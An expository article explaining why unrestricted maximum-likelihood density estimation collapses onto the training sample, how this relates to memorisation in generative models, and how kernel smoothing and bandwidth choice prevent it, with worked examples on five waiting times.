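# Why learning a distribution from finite data drifts toward memorisation, and how smoothing prevents it

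## What it means to learn a distribution from a sample

Density estimation is the branch of statistics that tries to recover an unknown probability distribution from a finite number of observations. The statistician assumes that one random process produced all the observations and tries to describe that process well enough to say how likely other values are, or to generate new ones. Image generators and chatbots apply the same idea at a much larger scale, learning a distribution over pictures or text from examples and then drawing from it.

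If nothing restricts the choice of distribution, the one that best fits a finite sample puts all its probability on the observations themselves, so sampling from it can only repeat them. Statisticians met this problem in the 1950s and answered it mostly by smoothing, which means spreading the probability of each observation over nearby values. The problem returns with neural networks because they are flexible enough to fit the observations this closely.

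### Distributions and densities

A probability distribution gives every event a probability between 0 and 1, and all the outcomes together have probability 1. For a fair die, each face has probability 1/6.

Height is continuous, so the probability that a person is exactly 170 centimetres tall, to infinitely many decimal places, is zero, and only ranges of heights have positive probability. A density therefore measures probability per unit of length, or per unit of area or volume when the data have more dimensions. *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (Papamakarios, 2019) describes the density at a point as the probability of landing in a small ball around that point, divided by the ball's volume, in the limit as the ball shrinks. The probability of a range is the area under the density curve over that range.

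A density can exceed 1 because it is a ratio. If a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1/2, its density curve has height 2, because the area under the curve must be 1 and the base is 1/2 wide. The probability of landing between 0.1 and 0.2 is still below 1, at 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If the interval were one thousandth wide, the height would be 1,000, and it would keep growing without limit as the interval narrowed.

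The limit of that squeezing is the Dirac delta, or spike, which puts a whole unit of probability on a single point. Lecture notes from MIT define it as a function that is zero everywhere except at one point and integrates to 1. No ordinary function can do this, because a single point contributes no area, however high the curve goes there. A distribution concentrated on separate points therefore has no density in the ordinary sense, as Papamakarios notes.

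### The sample and the empirical distribution

A sample consists of n observations, which statisticians usually assume were drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. According to the MIT notes, this assumption is false in almost every real problem. For example, life expectancy changes over time, so a model fitted to older records will be inaccurate on newer ones. The theory of density estimation still mostly relies on the assumption.

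The numbers 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 are enough to illustrate most of what follows. It may help to think of them as waiting times in minutes.

The most literal summary of a sample is its empirical distribution, (1/n) Σ δ(x − xᵢ), which puts a spike of weight 1/n on each of the n observations. For the five waiting times, each spike has weight 1/5. The probability of waiting less than 3 minutes is then 3/5, which seems reasonable. But the probability of waiting between 5 and 7 minutes is zero, and five observations are too few to conclude that a six-minute wait is impossible.

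### Likelihood, and one normal curve for five points

To choose between candidate distributions, statisticians can compare their likelihoods. A candidate's likelihood is the product of the densities it assigns to the sample points (or of the probabilities, if the data are discrete). Suppose the observations are 0.1 and 0.3. The uniform distribution between 0 and 1/2 has density 2 at both points, so its likelihood is 4. The uniform distribution between 0 and 1 has density 1 at both, so its likelihood is only 1. If a third observation is 0.7, the narrower distribution has density zero there, so its likelihood falls to zero, while the wider distribution's likelihood remains 1.

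A product of thousands of small numbers is awkward to handle, so in practice people add up their logarithms. The sum, called the log-likelihood, ranks candidates in the same order. With natural logarithms, a likelihood of 4 becomes about 1.39, and a likelihood of zero becomes minus infinity.

Maximum likelihood selects the candidate with the highest score, so the result depends heavily on which candidates are considered. In a parametric problem, they all share one formula with a fixed number of adjustable quantities. The one-dimensional normal distribution, or bell curve, has two, its mean and its variance. Papamakarios gives the values that maximise the likelihood: the mean is the average of the data, and the variance is the average squared deviation from that mean. For the five waiting times, the mean is 15/5 = 3. The squared deviations are 9, 4, 1, 1 and 25, so the variance is 40/5 = 8.

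| Observation | Density under the fitted normal | Logarithm of the density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | −2.52 |
| 1 | 0.110 | −2.21 |
| 2 | 0.133 | −2.02 |
| 4 | 0.133 | −2.02 |
| 8 | 0.030 | −3.52 |

The last column adds up to about −12.3, which is the highest log-likelihood any normal curve gives these points. If the mean stays at 3 but the variance is cut to 1, the log-likelihood falls to about −24.6, mainly because the density at the observation 8 is then close to zero. If the variance is raised to 100, it falls to about −16.3, because the density is low everywhere. A single bell curve has to cover all five points, so making it very narrow doesn't raise the likelihood.

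The fitted curve fixes the oddity in the empirical distribution by giving a wait of between 5 and 7 minutes a probability of about 16%. But it also gives a probability of about 14% to waits of less than zero minutes, which are impossible. More data would not reliably correct this kind of error, because a bell curve has one peak and tails in both directions whatever the shape of the true distribution.

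Nonparametric density estimation is appealing because it allows the true density to be anything. *Density Estimation*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, describes the aim as estimating the density "with as few assumptions" as possible. Some assumption is still necessary. If every density is a candidate, the likelihood has no maximum, because it can always be raised by putting a taller and narrower bump on each observation. One common choice is to assume smoothness, so that nearby points have similar densities. Papamakarios explains that this lets the model fill in small regions that happen to hold no data, where it might otherwise have assigned zero density. Kernel density estimates, which average one small bump per observation, build this assumption in directly.

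### How far one distribution is from another

Whether an estimate is any good depends on how one measures its distance from the truth, and different measures can give very different verdicts.

The L1 distance between two densities p and q is ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx, the total area between the two curves. It runs from 0, when they agree, to 2, when they don't overlap. For the two uniform distributions above, the curves differ by 1 everywhere from 0 to 1, so the distance is 1.

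Devroye and Györfi (2002), in *Distribution and Density Estimation*, favour this measure because it translates directly into probabilities. Half the L1 distance is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If the L1 distance is below 0.04, no probability can be off by more than 0.02. In the uniform example, the difference is largest for the event "the number exceeds 1/2", which has probability 0 under the narrow distribution and 1/2 under the wide one. Half the L1 distance is also the fraction of a sample that you would have to change, on average, to turn it into a sample from the other distribution, which in this example is half the numbers.

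The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average log-ratio of the two densities, with the average taken under the first:

KL(p ‖ q) = ∫ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)] dx

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly q approximates p, and its value depends on their order. If p is the narrow uniform and q is the wide one, the ratio p/q is 2 wherever p is positive, so the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. If they are swapped, the divergence is infinite because half of the draws from p land where q is zero. Carnegie Mellon University's notes advise against using this measure for nonparametric density estimation because the tails of the densities completely dominate it.

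Even so, it is the measure behind much of modern generative modelling, because of its link to likelihood. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out the derivation. The logarithm of the ratio splits into log p(x) minus log q(x). The average of log p(x) depends only on the truth, so no choice of model can change it. Making the divergence small is therefore the same task as making the average of log q(x) large, and that average is the log-likelihood per observation that one would get from unlimited data. With only n observations to hand, training uses the average over the sample instead. (For the normal fit above, that is −12.3/5, or about −2.46.)

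Substituting the sample average is mostly harmless when the model is a bell curve, but it changes the target when the model is very flexible. The model with the best possible score on the sample average is the one that fits the empirical distribution most closely, and that distribution differs from the true one.

An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true distribution, in a stated distance, as n grows. The same estimate can be consistent in one distance and not in another, and the empirical distribution is an example. Devroye and Györfi begin with the Glivenko-Cantelli theorem, by which the share of observations below any threshold converges to the true probability, for all thresholds at once, whatever the distribution. The empirical distribution is therefore consistent if distance is measured by the largest error over all thresholds. But if the true distribution is continuous, the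 total variation distance between the two is always 1, the maximum, because the empirical distribution gives probability 1 to the sampled points and the true distribution gives them probability 0, however large the sample.

They also prove that no method is consistent in total variation for every distribution. For any method, there is a distribution for which the error stays above 1/4 at every sample size. If the true distribution has a density, though, even a histogram with suitably chosen bins converges to it.

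### Generative models and memorisation

A generative model is a learned distribution from which one can draw new examples. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the problem in the same terms as density estimation: given a finite set of independent samples from an unknown distribution, the goal is to generate more samples from that distribution. In a modern system, a neural network represents the distribution, and one example may be an image of a million numbers.

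By this definition, the normal curve fitted to the waiting times is a generative model, though a crude one. It might produce 5.3, then 0.7, then −1.6, which is impossible for a waiting time. The empirical distribution is also a generative model, but it can only produce 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8.

This is pure memorisation. Most real cases are partial, so a useful definition allows for degrees. Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, compare the model's distribution with the true one near each training point. A generated example counts as a copy of a training point if it falls in a ball around that point to which the model gives at least λ times the true probability. The ball's true probability must also be at most γ, a small limit that keeps a model from being counted as copying merely because it favours some broad region. The user chooses λ and γ.

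If waiting times are uniform between 0 and 10 minutes, the true probability of landing within 0.1 minutes of the observation at 4 is 0.02. The empirical distribution gives that interval a probability of 0.2, ten times too much, and if the interval shrinks to 0.01 minutes on either side, the probability is a hundred times too large. The fitted normal gives the wider interval about 0.027, only a third more than the true value. Under this definition, every draw from the empirical distribution is a copy, while a model that matches the true distribution exactly copies nothing, even though some of its draws will land near training points by chance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the definition misses some kinds of copying. It would not catch an image generator that put a colour filter over its training pictures, because the filtered pictures are far from the originals when compared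 pixel by pixel.

For text, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) offers a looser version of the same idea. A language model has memorised a passage when training has led it to place unusually high probability on that sequence. The match need not be exact, and the paper gives the example of a passage with a semicolon in place of a comma. On this account, memorisation is a property of the model's distribution, and researchers observe it through the model's outputs.

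Generalisation is the opposite of memorisation, but it takes more than avoiding copies. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) requires that the model's distribution be close to the true one and that no individual output be anomalously close to a training point. The bell curve for waiting times easily meets the second requirement but not the first, because it describes waiting times poorly.

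A network that learns to label photographs can fit its training labels perfectly and still do well on new photographs. But a generative model with zero training loss typically reproduces its training examples or slight variations on them, as Maillard and Goldt (2026) point out in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*. They describe an experiment in which Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two image models on sets of face photographs with no picture in common, then had both generate images from the same random noise. Each model returned pictures from its own set when the training sets were small, but the two produced almost the same new face when the sets were large.

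Memorisation defeats the purpose of learning a distribution, because someone who wanted new examples gets old ones back. In *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) also warn that outsiders may be able to extract training data from a finished model, which creates privacy and copyright risks. For medical images, *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) treats copying as a way for a patient's identity to leak. Copyright disputes have already reached the courts, and Lemley and Cooper count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. They expect judges to decide that a language model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract.

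## Why maximum likelihood over all distributions puts spikes on the data, 1956 to 1975

The proof that an unrestricted maximum likelihood fit returns its own sample takes a few lines. The empirical distribution has the highest likelihood of any discrete distribution, but for continuous distributions the likelihood can always be made higher, so no best fit exists.

### Equal weights on the sample points

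Suppose that a distribution gives probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to n different sample points. Its likelihood is the product of those probabilities. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the nth root of a product of n non-negative numbers is never larger than their average, and it equals the average only when all the numbers are the same. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so

(p₁ p₂ ⋯ pₙ)^(1/n) ≤ (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n ≤ 1/n.

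The likelihood is therefore at most (1/n)ⁿ, and only equal weights of 1/n reach that value. The lecture notes *Empirical Likelihood* give this argument for distributions that put all their probability on the sample points. The argument also covers distributions that put some probability elsewhere, because their pᵢ add up to less than 1 and the second inequality becomes strict.

For waiting times of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes, equal weights give a likelihood of (1/5)⁵ = 0.00032. Raising the weight on 8 to 0.4 and lowering the others to 0.15 gives a lower likelihood, about 0.00020. Giving a tenth of the probability to a six-minute wait and sharing the rest equally among the observed times gives about 0.00019. Any probability given to a value outside the sample lowers the likelihood.

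### Bumps of shrinking width

For densities, replace each spike with a box of width h, centred on the observation and holding probability 1/n. The box has height 1/(nh). If the boxes don't overlap, that is also the density at each observation, and the likelihood is

L = (1/(nh))ⁿ.

As the box width h shrinks, the same probability is concentrated in narrower boxes, and L grows without limit. With boxes of width 1, the density at each of the five waiting times is 0.2 and the log-likelihood is about −8.0, higher than the −12.3 of the best normal curve. A width of 0.1 gives a density of 2 and a log-likelihood of 3.5, and a width of 0.001 gives a density of 200 and a log-likelihood of 26.5. Every tenfold cut in the width adds about 11.5 to the log-likelihood.

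The textbook section *Maximum penalized likelihood estimators* uses the same boxes to show that the likelihood has no finite maximum over densities. The argument still holds when boxes overlap, because a neighbouring box can only add to the density at an observation. It also doesn't depend on the shape of the bump. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a multidimensional log-concave density* (Cule, Samworth and Stewart, 2008) uses narrow normal curves to reach the same conclusion in any number of dimensions.

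Narrowing the boxes raises the likelihood faster in high dimensions. A d-dimensional box of width h has volume hᵈ, so its height is 1/(nhᵈ), and halving the width adds d × log 2 to the log-density at every observation. For an image made of a million numbers, the log-density rises by about 693,000.

### In what sense the answer is a set of spikes

Textbooks often summarise this by saying that the maximum likelihood estimate of a density is (1/n) Σ δ(x − xᵢ), an equal mixture of Dirac deltas on the data. The course notes *Non-parametric Density Estimation* state this "without proof". *Estimating density functions* (Dong and Wets, 2000) gives the same solution and calls it "somewhat meaningless".

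Taken literally, the statement is false. A spike has no density, so it has no likelihood in the ordinary sense. If we treat its height as infinite anyway, spikes with weights of 0.9, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.025 have infinite likelihood, but so do equally weighted spikes, so maximising likelihood doesn't favour equal weights.

One way to repair it is to take a limit. For a width h smaller than the smallest gap between observations, we maximise the likelihood over all mixtures of boxes of width h, wherever their centres lie. The density at an observation is 1/h times the total weight of the boxes that cover it. No box can cover two observations, so these totals add up to at most 1, and by the same inequality as before, the likelihood is highest when each total is 1/n. As h goes to zero, the boxes close in on the observations and the best mixture converges to the empirical distribution.

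A sequence of densities can have a likelihood that grows without limit and still not converge to the empirical distribution. Suppose half the probability stays in a uniform distribution between 0 and 10 minutes, while the other half goes into five shrinking boxes. The log-likelihood is about 23.0 at width 0.001 and grows without limit as the boxes narrow, yet half the draws from this model will always be new waiting times. But putting all the probability in the boxes gives 26.5 at the same width, and for narrow boxes the gap stays at about 3.5, so a procedure that keeps increasing the likelihood can do so by dropping the uniform part.

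The other repair is to change the definition of maximum likelihood so that it covers spikes. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz did this in 1956 by comparing distributions two at a time. Gill (1986) writes out the definition in *Non- and semi-parametric maximum likelihood estimators and the von Mises method*. Any two distributions P and Q both have a density relative to their sum, P + Q, even if one consists of spikes and the other is a smooth curve. The two densities at a point are the shares of the combined probability there that come from P and from Q. P is a maximum likelihood estimate if, for every other distribution Q in the model, the product of P's shares over all the observations is at least as large as the product of Q's.

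At each observed waiting time, the empirical distribution has probability 1/5 and the fitted normal curve has none, so their shares are 1 and 0, and so are the products of those shares. The same is true for any other density. If the empirical distribution is instead compared with another discrete distribution that gives the observations probabilities pᵢ, the shares are (1/5)/(1/5 + pᵢ) and pᵢ/(1/5 + pᵢ). The denominators match, so only the numerators matter, and (1/5)⁵ is larger than the product of the pᵢ. The empirical distribution is therefore exactly the maximum likelihood estimate over all distributions, without taking a limit.

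That depends on the model including discrete distributions. Gill points out that the empirical distribution "should be" the estimate, but lies outside a model that contains only continuous distributions. No maximum likelihood estimate then exists, because for any density there is another with taller bumps on the data, and so a higher likelihood. Adding discrete distributions to the model solves the problem in this simple case. Gill notes that in more complicated models, such as Cox's regression model for survival times, there are several natural ways to add them that lead to different estimates.

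Gill also mentions a technical problem that the statistician Fritz Scholz addressed in 1980. Changing a density at a single point doesn't change any probability, so one could set any density to a billion at the five observations and claim an enormous likelihood. The proof with boxes doesn't rely on this, because each box is tall over a whole interval.

In *Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Presence of Infinitely Many Incidental Parameters* (1956), Kiefer and Wolfowitz study problems in which every observation has its own hidden quantity, such as fitting a straight line when both coordinates contain measurement error. They assume that the hidden quantities come independently from one unknown distribution, but do not assume a particular formula for it. Under regularity conditions, maximum likelihood recovers both the line and that distribution as the sample grows.

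The likelihood can't grow without limit here, even though the hidden distribution is unrestricted, because nobody observes the hidden values directly. Suppose someone times each wait with a stopwatch whose error is normal with a standard deviation of 1 minute. Whatever the distribution of true waits, even if it is all spikes, the density of the recorded times can't exceed 0.40, the peak of the error curve. The log-likelihood of five recorded times therefore can't exceed −4.6. Noise of a known size sets a minimum width for the bumps in the density of recorded times, which limits their height.

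### The same result as a divergence

Maximising the likelihood is equivalent to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the empirical distribution to the model. For a discrete model q, the definition gives

KL(empirical ‖ q) = Σ (1/n) log [(1/n) / q(xᵢ)] = −log n − (1/n) Σ log q(xᵢ).

The first term depends only on the sample size, and the second is minus the average log-likelihood. Raising the average log-likelihood therefore lowers the sum of the two terms by the same amount.

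This leads to a second proof that the empirical distribution maximises the likelihood. *Efficient Likelihood Estimation and Related Tests* shows that the divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of −log of a quantity is at least −log of its average. Here the quantity is the ratio q/p, and its average under p is the probability that q assigns to the region where p is positive. That probability is at most 1, so −log of it is at least zero. The divergence from the empirical distribution is about 0.09 for the uneven weights above, with 0.4 on one waiting time and 0.15 on each of the others, and zero for equal weights.

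With densities, the divergence is infinite for every candidate, because the empirical distribution gives all its probability to points where the model gives none. We can still rank the candidates if we replace the spikes with non-overlapping boxes of width h. The divergence to a model q is then log(1/(nh)) minus the average of log q over the boxes. At h = 0.001, this is about 7.76 for the fitted normal curve and 8.56 for a normal curve with the same mean and a variance of 100. At h = 0.000001, it is about 14.67 and 15.47. Both go to infinity as h shrinks, but the difference stays at 0.80, which is the difference between the two curves' average log-likelihoods.

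With unlimited data, the true distribution replaces the sample, and the same minimisation leads to the true density. Dong and Wets add that if the candidates don't include the true density, the minimiser is the candidate closest to it in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

With a finite sample, the distribution that maximises likelihood over all distributions is the empirical distribution, which puts all its probability on the observed points. Pham (2026) likewise notes in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* that training rewards a neural model for giving high probability to its training examples, so a model that returns exact copies of them meets the training objective in a narrow sense.

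### Small families with the same fault

Maximum likelihood can fail even when the class of allowed densities is restricted. De Montricher, Tapia and Thompson (1974), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Probability Densities by Penalty Function Methods*, argued that the problem has no solution over any class that can approximate a Dirac delta at any point. Most infinite-dimensional classes have this property. In the version published in 1975, they begin by stating that the nonparametric estimate does not exist, and propose penalising rough curves as the remedy.

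The argument works when the class contains mixtures of its members as well as arbitrarily tall, narrow densities. One part of a mixture can then be narrow while other parts cover the remaining data. The family of uniform distributions also contains arbitrarily tall, narrow boxes, but its likelihood has a maximum because a single narrow box can't cover all five observations. For the waiting times, the best interval runs from 0 to 8.

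De Montricher and colleagues also warned that large finite-dimensional families are nearly as bad. Histograms are an example, because the usual histogram is the maximum likelihood estimate among densities that are constant on each of a fixed set of bins. Dividing the range from 0 to 10 minutes into 10, 100 or 10,000 equal bins gives the waiting times log-likelihoods of −8.0, 3.5 and 26.5, the same as for the boxes. Each of these problems has a solution, but as the number of bins grows, the problem approaches one that has no solution. Adding parameters to describe the true distribution more accurately also moves the estimate toward spikes on the data.

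The likelihood can be unbounded even when a model has only a few parameters. A mixture of two normal curves has five: two means, two variances and the proportion belonging to the first curve. The *Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences*' entry *Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2006) credits Kiefer and Wolfowitz with showing that the likelihood of this mixture is unbounded. If one curve is centred exactly on an observation and its variance goes to zero, the density there goes to infinity, while the other curve keeps the density at the remaining observations above zero.

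For example, a mixture for the waiting times can give half its weight to the normal curve with mean 3 and variance 8, and half to a narrow curve centred on 4, one of the five observations. The log-likelihood is −7.7 when the narrow curve has a standard deviation of 0.001, −0.8 at one millionth, and 6.1 at one billionth. It rises in the same way if the narrow curve is centred on any of the other four observations.

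Mixtures can still be fitted even though their likelihood is unbounded. The same encyclopedia entry gives Harald Cramér's theorem that, under smoothness conditions and with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows, there is a point near the true parameters where the slope of the log-likelihood is zero. People can look for such a point and ignore the solutions where the likelihood is infinite. If the slope is zero at several points, the theorem doesn't identify the right one, and the entry suggests taking the one closest to another estimate already known to be consistent.

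Requiring the density to have a single peak rules out a row of separate spikes, but Cule and colleagues note that a modified spike argument shows the likelihood is still unbounded. For example, a single-peaked density can put half its probability evenly between 0 and 10 minutes and the other half in a narrow box around 4. Its log-likelihood is −5.8 at a box width of 0.001 and 1.1 at a width of one millionth, and it grows without limit as the box narrows.

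*Limit distribution theory for maximum likelihood estimation of a log-concave density* (2007) notes that, because the maximum likelihood estimate is not well defined for this class of densities, the known estimators of the peak all involve a more or less ad hoc choice. *Theoretical properties of the log-concave maximum likelihood estimator of a multidimensional density* (2009) also treats the lack of a maximum as established. A maximum does exist under the stronger condition that the logarithm of the density is concave.

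### Where the empirical distribution is a good estimate

The empirical distribution is among the most successful estimates in statistics, and for many purposes there is nothing wrong with a method that selects it. Its mean is the sample mean, and its estimate of the probability that a value falls below a fixed threshold has a standard error of at most 1/(2√n), or 0.05 for 100 observations and 0.005 for 10,000. Gill lists the empirical distribution function among the estimators that are asymptotically efficient, meaning that in large samples no regular estimator has a smaller spread around the truth.

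The spikes can even be useful. *Empirical Likelihood* analyses 15 of Charles Darwin's measurements of how much taller cross-fertilised plants grew than self-fertilised ones. The average difference is 2.61, but a heavy lower tail makes a normal model doubtful. The notes keep all the probability on the 15 observed values, which avoids having to model how likely the values between them are. For each possible true mean, they find the largest possible product of the 15 probabilities, given that the distribution must have that mean. The means whose largest product is at least about 15% of the unrestricted maximum form a 95% interval from 0.17 to 4.27.

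If the true distribution is discrete, the empirical distribution also converges in L1 distance. Its expected error is at most Σ √(pᵢ/n), summed over the possible outcomes. For a fair die this is √(6/n), or 0.1 after 600 rolls. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer, 2020) bounds the error in total variation from the sample alone, with no assumptions about the distribution. The bounds use the half-norm of the observed frequencies, which is the square of the sum of their square roots, divided by n. If all n observations are different, the half-norm is n, so the ratio is always 1 and the bounds do not approach zero as the sample grows. This happens with continuous data because exact repeats have probability zero.

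Kullback-Leibler divergence is a stricter measure, even for discrete data. If one face of the die has not come up yet, the empirical distribution gives it probability zero, and the divergence from the truth to the estimate is infinite. Word counts have the same problem with words that are missing from the sample. Devroye and Györfi report a theorem showing that no method avoids this problem in general. For any way of estimating a distribution on the positive integers, there is some distribution with finite entropy for which the divergence is infinite.

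As the previous section noted, the empirical distribution of continuous data stays at the maximum L1 distance from the true distribution, which is 2. Densities that approach the spikes also approach this maximum, for example when the true distribution of waiting times is uniform between 0 and 10 minutes.

| Estimate from the five waiting times | Log-likelihood | L1 distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
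| Fitted normal curve | −12.3 | 0.55 |
| Boxes of width 1 | −8.0 | 1.10 |
| Boxes of width 0.1 | 3.5 | 1.91 |
| Boxes of width 0.001 | 26.5 | 1.999 |

In this table, every gain in likelihood comes with a larger error. The normal curve describes a uniform distribution poorly, but it is much closer to the truth than any estimate with a higher likelihood.

Devroye and Györfi mention the task of deciding between two unknown continuous distributions by comparing likelihoods, where this matters. Suppose two clinics have each recorded a thousand waiting times, and a patient who waited 5.37 minutes can't remember which clinic it was. Unless one of the records contains exactly that time, both empirical distributions give it probability zero, and the comparison is useless. Spreading each observation over nearby values could make the comparison useful, because the estimates would then depend on how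 many waits at each clinic were close to 5.37 minutes.

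## Kernel density estimates and how fast the bandwidth may shrink, 1956 to 1985

A kernel density estimate replaces the spike on each observation with a small bump and averages the bumps. If the bumps are normal curves with a standard deviation of 1 minute, the five waiting times give a wait of 5.37 minutes a density of 0.034 instead of zero, so the patient's question about the two clinics can be answered. The width of the bumps is the bandwidth, h. Very narrow bumps are hardly better than spikes, while wide ones blur the shape of the true distribution. So h has to shrink as the sample grows, but not too fast, and statisticians worked out the limit on how fast between 1956 and 1985.

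### Blurring the empirical distribution

Rosenblatt (1956), in *Remarks on Some Nonparametric Estimates of a Density Function*, began by estimating the density at a point as the share of observations within a distance h of it, divided by 2h, the length of that window. At 3 minutes, with h = 1.5, the window runs from 1.5 to 4.5 minutes and contains two of the five waiting times, so the estimate is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges had already used an estimate of this kind to decide which of two populations an observation came from, as in the clinic problem.

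Rosenblatt then allowed other shapes of window. In d dimensions, the general formula is

f̂(x) = (1/(n hᵈ)) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h),

where the kernel K is itself a density, usually symmetric around zero. Dividing by hᵈ keeps the total probability at 1. The estimate inherits its smoothness from K, so a box gives a jagged estimate and a normal curve gives a smooth one. Parzen (1962), in *On Estimation of a Probability Density Function and Mode*, developed the theory further and applied it to locating a density's peak, and Cacoullos (1966), in *Estimation of a multivariate density*, extended it to several dimensions. Many statisticians call it the Parzen-Rosenblatt estimate, though Devroye and Györfi also credit work by Hirotugu Akaike from 1954.

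The same formula describes the empirical distribution after blurring. *Kernel Density Estimation Bias under Minimal Assumptions* (2019) writes it as the convolution of the kernel with the average of n Dirac deltas. A convolution is the density of the sum of two independent random quantities, so we can sample from a kernel estimate by picking one of the n training points at random and adding noise of scale h. If the training point is 4 minutes and the noise is 0.6, the new waiting time is 4.6 minutes.

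Every draw therefore starts as a copy of a training point. With h = 0.001, the added noise is so small that the draw is still practically a copy. With h = 1, a draw of 1.4 minutes could easily have started from 0, 1 or 2, and in a large sample with a sensible bandwidth, hundreds of training points could have produced it. Whether a draw is a new example or a copy here depends on the size of the noise compared with the gaps between observations.

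With normal bumps and h = 1, the estimate gives a wait of 5 to 7 minutes a probability of about 6% instead of zero. It also gives negative waits a probability of about 14%, no better than the fitted normal curve, but more data allows narrower bumps, which put less probability below zero.

Maximum likelihood can't choose h, because it always favours narrower bumps, as it did with the boxes.

### Why some bias is unavoidable

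An estimate is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the true value. Rosenblatt proved that, under mild conditions, no density estimate can be unbiased at every point for every continuous density.

If an unbiased estimate of the density existed, integrating it from a to b would give an unbiased estimate of the probability that an observation falls between those limits. The only unbiased estimate of that probability that ignores the order of the observations is the share of the sample in the interval, so the estimated density would have to integrate to exactly that share over every interval. This is impossible because the share jumps by 1/n whenever a limit crosses an observation, while the area under an ordinary curve changes continuously as the limits move.

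Requiring zero bias produces the spikes. Anyone who wants a density has to accept some bias, and the useful question is how much stability a given amount of bias adds.

### Bias of order h squared, variance of order 1/(n hᵈ)

The bias is easiest to follow in one dimension. van Es (1991), in *Aspects of nonparametric density estimation*, goes through the steps. The average of the estimate over all samples is the true density blurred by the kernel:

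E f̂(x) = ∫ K(u) f(x + hu) du.

If f has two continuous derivatives, then for small h

f(x + hu) ≈ f(x) + hu f′(x) + ½ h²u² f″(x).

Now multiply by K(u) and integrate. The first term gives f(x), because K integrates to 1. The second vanishes because K is symmetric, so that the slope to the left cancels the slope to the right. What remains is the bias,

bias ≈ ½ κ h² f″(x), where κ = ∫ u² K(u) du.

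The bias is negative at peaks and positive in valleys, so smoothing lowers the peaks and raises the valleys. In d dimensions, the sum of the second derivatives replaces f″. The formula doesn't include the sample size, so collecting more data without changing h leaves the bias unchanged.

For the variance, note that f̂(x) is an average of n independent terms, so its variance is 1/n times the variance of a single term. The mean square of one term is

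∫ h⁻²ᵈ K((x − z)/h)² f(z) dz ≈ h⁻ᵈ f(x) R, where R = ∫ K(u)² du.

To get the variance we subtract the square of the term's mean, which is about f(x)² and becomes negligible as h⁻ᵈ grows. So

variance ≈ R f(x)/(n hᵈ).

The quantity n hᵈ f(x) is roughly the number of observations within about h of x. A count of 100 typically varies by about 10, or 10%, while a count of 1 varies by about 100%. Dividing a count by a fixed volume leaves these percentages unchanged.

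### The best bandwidth

Adding the squared bias to the variance and integrating over x gives the total squared error. It has the form A h⁴ + B/(n hᵈ), where A depends on how curved the true density is and B = R. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives

4A h³ = dB/(n hᵈ⁺¹), so that hᵈ⁺⁴ = dB/(4An).

The best bandwidth is therefore of order n^(−1/(d+4)). With this bandwidth, both parts of the error are of order n^(−4/(d+4)). Biroli and Mézard (2024) give the same result with its constants in *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*. In one dimension, the bandwidth shrinks like n^(−1/5) and the squared error like n^(−4/5), as Rosenblatt found in 1956.

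At the best bandwidth in one dimension, variance makes up four fifths of the error and squared bias one fifth. Doubling that bandwidth multiplies the total error by about 3.6, and halving it by about 1.6. The shape of the kernel matters far less. The best non-negative kernel for squared error in one dimension is V. A. Epanechnikov's parabola, but using a normal curve instead raises the smallest achievable error by only 4%, and using a box raises it by 6%.

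The formula for the best h contains the curvature of the true density, which nobody knows. One way out is to work out the curvature as though the density were normal with the sample's standard deviation s. Devroye and Penrod (1984), in *The Consistency of Automatic Kernel Density Estimates*, credit Paul Deheuvels with the first thorough development of this approach, in 1977. For a normal density, ∫ f″(x)² dx = 3/(8√π s⁵). For a normal kernel, as the online textbook section *Bandwidth selection* notes, κ = 1 and R = 1/(2√π). The square roots of π cancel, and

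h = (4/(3n))^(1/5) s ≈ 1.06 s n^(−1/5).

Statistical software, including SAS's *The KDE Procedure*, still offers this rule. It works well for densities close to normal but can oversmooth those with several peaks. From 1974 statisticians also developed ways to choose h from the data without such a reference curve.

The results below compare the rule with a bandwidth of 1/n at the peak of a normal density with s = 1, where the true height is 0.399.

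| Sample size n | Bandwidth h | n h | Average estimate at the peak | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 (rule) | 42 | 0.368 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 (rule) | 1,680 | 0.393 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.01 (1/n) | 1 | 0.399 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 (1/n) | 1 | 0.399 | 0.34 |

With h = 1/n the bias nearly disappears, but the estimate varies from sample to sample by almost as much as the density itself, and a hundred times more data doesn't reduce that variation. Near the peak, neighbouring observations are on average about 2.5/n apart, which is 2.5 bandwidths at any sample size. The spikes get closer together and narrower at the same rate, so they never merge into a smooth curve. Under the rule, about 33 observations lie within one bandwidth of the peak when n is 100, and about 1,330 when n is 10,000.

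### The exact condition for consistency

These calculations assume a smooth density and measure squared error. For L1 distance, there is a sharper result that assumes nothing about the density. Devroye (1983), in *The Equivalence of Weak, Strong and Complete Convergence in L1*, proved that the kernel estimate approaches the true density in L1 distance if

h → 0 and n hᵈ → ∞,

and that, when the kernel is a density, it does so only if both hold. The bandwidth must shrink, but more slowly than n^(−1/d).

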